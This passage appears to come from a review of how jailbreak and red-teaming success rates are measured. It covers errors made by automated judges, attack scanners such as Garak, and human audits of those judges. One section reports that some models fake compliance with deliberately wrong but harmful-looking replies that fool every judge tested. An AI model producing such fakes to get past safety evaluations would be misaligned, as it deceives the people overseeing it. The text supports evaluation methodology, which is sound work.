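An evaluator who knows the two error rates can undo the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that in this notation is

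corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%, which is the correct rate. With the same judge, a system that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to fail 30% of the time, and the formula corrects that rate to zero. Estimating the judge's error rates requires human-labeled replies. In a case like this, Lee and colleagues need about 200 of them for a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points. The judge must also err at the same rates on the test replies as on the labeled ones. If TPR equals FPR, the judge's verdicts carry no information and no correction is possible.

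Beyer and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of the published chart, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's replies safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). The judge had been harsher on Claude than on o1, since OpenAI's human check put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38).

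Repeated attempts magnify judge error. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 replies per request and another scored 31% with one. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent replies is harmful. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, so an attack on a perfectly safe model could also score 98%.

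A fair baseline gets as many attempts as the attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a 2023 Llama model and collected 50 replies to each, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks tested by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, although with a different judge.

Some requests used to test attacks are not clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues' set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one of ten requests about political activities where a helpful answer would clearly violate the policy in question. An attack can count as a success on the other nine without causing any harm.

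### The same replies under two evaluators

Companies often measure these rates with automated scanners, which send a model many attacks and report a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rates depend on the evaluator, the part of a scanner that labels each reply. They ran 25 attack categories from Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They labeled each reply twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with the language model Grok-4.1.

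In 22 of the 25 categories, the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of replies, the threshold the team had set. In six categories, they differed on more than half.

Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, so Erez and colleagues used a third language model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier for the 22 flagged categories and measured how often each evaluator agreed with it. The table gives each evaluator's accuracy overall and for some of the categories.

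| Attack category | Garak's evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 flagged categories | 72% | 89% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so Garak's rule and the verifier probably apply nearly opposite definitions of success in that category. Garak's evaluators were more accurate than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them gave slightly lower accuracy (89.3%) than replacing only the 17 that gained most (89.9%).

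These accuracies depend on the verifier, which makes errors itself. It agreed with a human annotator, the first author, on 93% of 200 replies. Ten of its 14 errors were false alarms. It may also make some of the same errors as Grok-4.1, which would make the 89% too high.

### Judges checked by people

*When Scanners Lie* used only 200 human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit, in which people rated 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, so just 22% of the flagged replies were real attack successes.

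The research team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. For one judge, the chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

The audit supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. People saw only replies that the first judge had flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. The audit also doesn't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. It does show that a flag alone is poor evidence of success, at least with these judges. In one comparison, an attack that samples many replies had the highest success rate, but it ranked last after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

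*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that five flags include a real success is 71%. But judges' errors are not independent. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict, and when all but one judge failed on a reply, the last usually failed too. A vote among judges therefore adds less evidence than the number of judges suggests, as does a second attack that follows the same misleading gradient as the first.

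Some models make the judge's task harder by giving replies that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a model that listed nonexistent chemicals. In a test where models could refuse, comply or fake compliance, some often chose to fake. When the researchers instructed models to write such fakes, the replies fooled every judge they tried, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still detect the deception, but using them requires access to those activations.

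Human labels don't automatically settle these cases. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model was trying to comply, so they could mark convincing instructions as harmful, and the attack could count as a success, even if the instructions would never work. Before asking anyone to label replies, an evaluator has to decide whether to measure the model's attempts to comply or how useful its replies would be to an attacker.

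### Proposals for cleaner measurements

Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into parts that researchers can score objectively. One option is to test for a narrow kind of harm, such as slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harm in general. Another is to compare attacks by how far they lower a fixed loss on the same model, which requires no judge. A third is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator then knows that a solution exists, as in the GPT-2 tests, and can check success by looking for the key.

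They acknowledge that such tests may come to differ from real threats. A deployed chat product may filter inputs and outputs and monitor its users, and people have used simple rewordings to find weaknesses that automated attacks had missed. The loss an attack reaches also depends on how well the attack searches, and the loss is an unreliable guide to harm.

To reduce noise in tests that keep realistic requests, Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, complete descriptions of the setup, equal computing budgets for the attacks being compared, and results reported with a margin of error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, which means many published differences between methods could be due to chance.

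They would also report results from at least two judges and have people check about 100 replies for each new attack or defense. On 5.27 million replies, the success rates from two common judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for judge error rates broken down by model and attack. Rando and colleagues give a reason to keep the judge separate from the defense. A system that used the same judge to block its own replies would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed most of the harm.

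Chouldechova and colleagues do not require a success rate from work that only aims to show that a failure is possible. One harmful reply is enough for that purpose, provided that someone competent has checked it.
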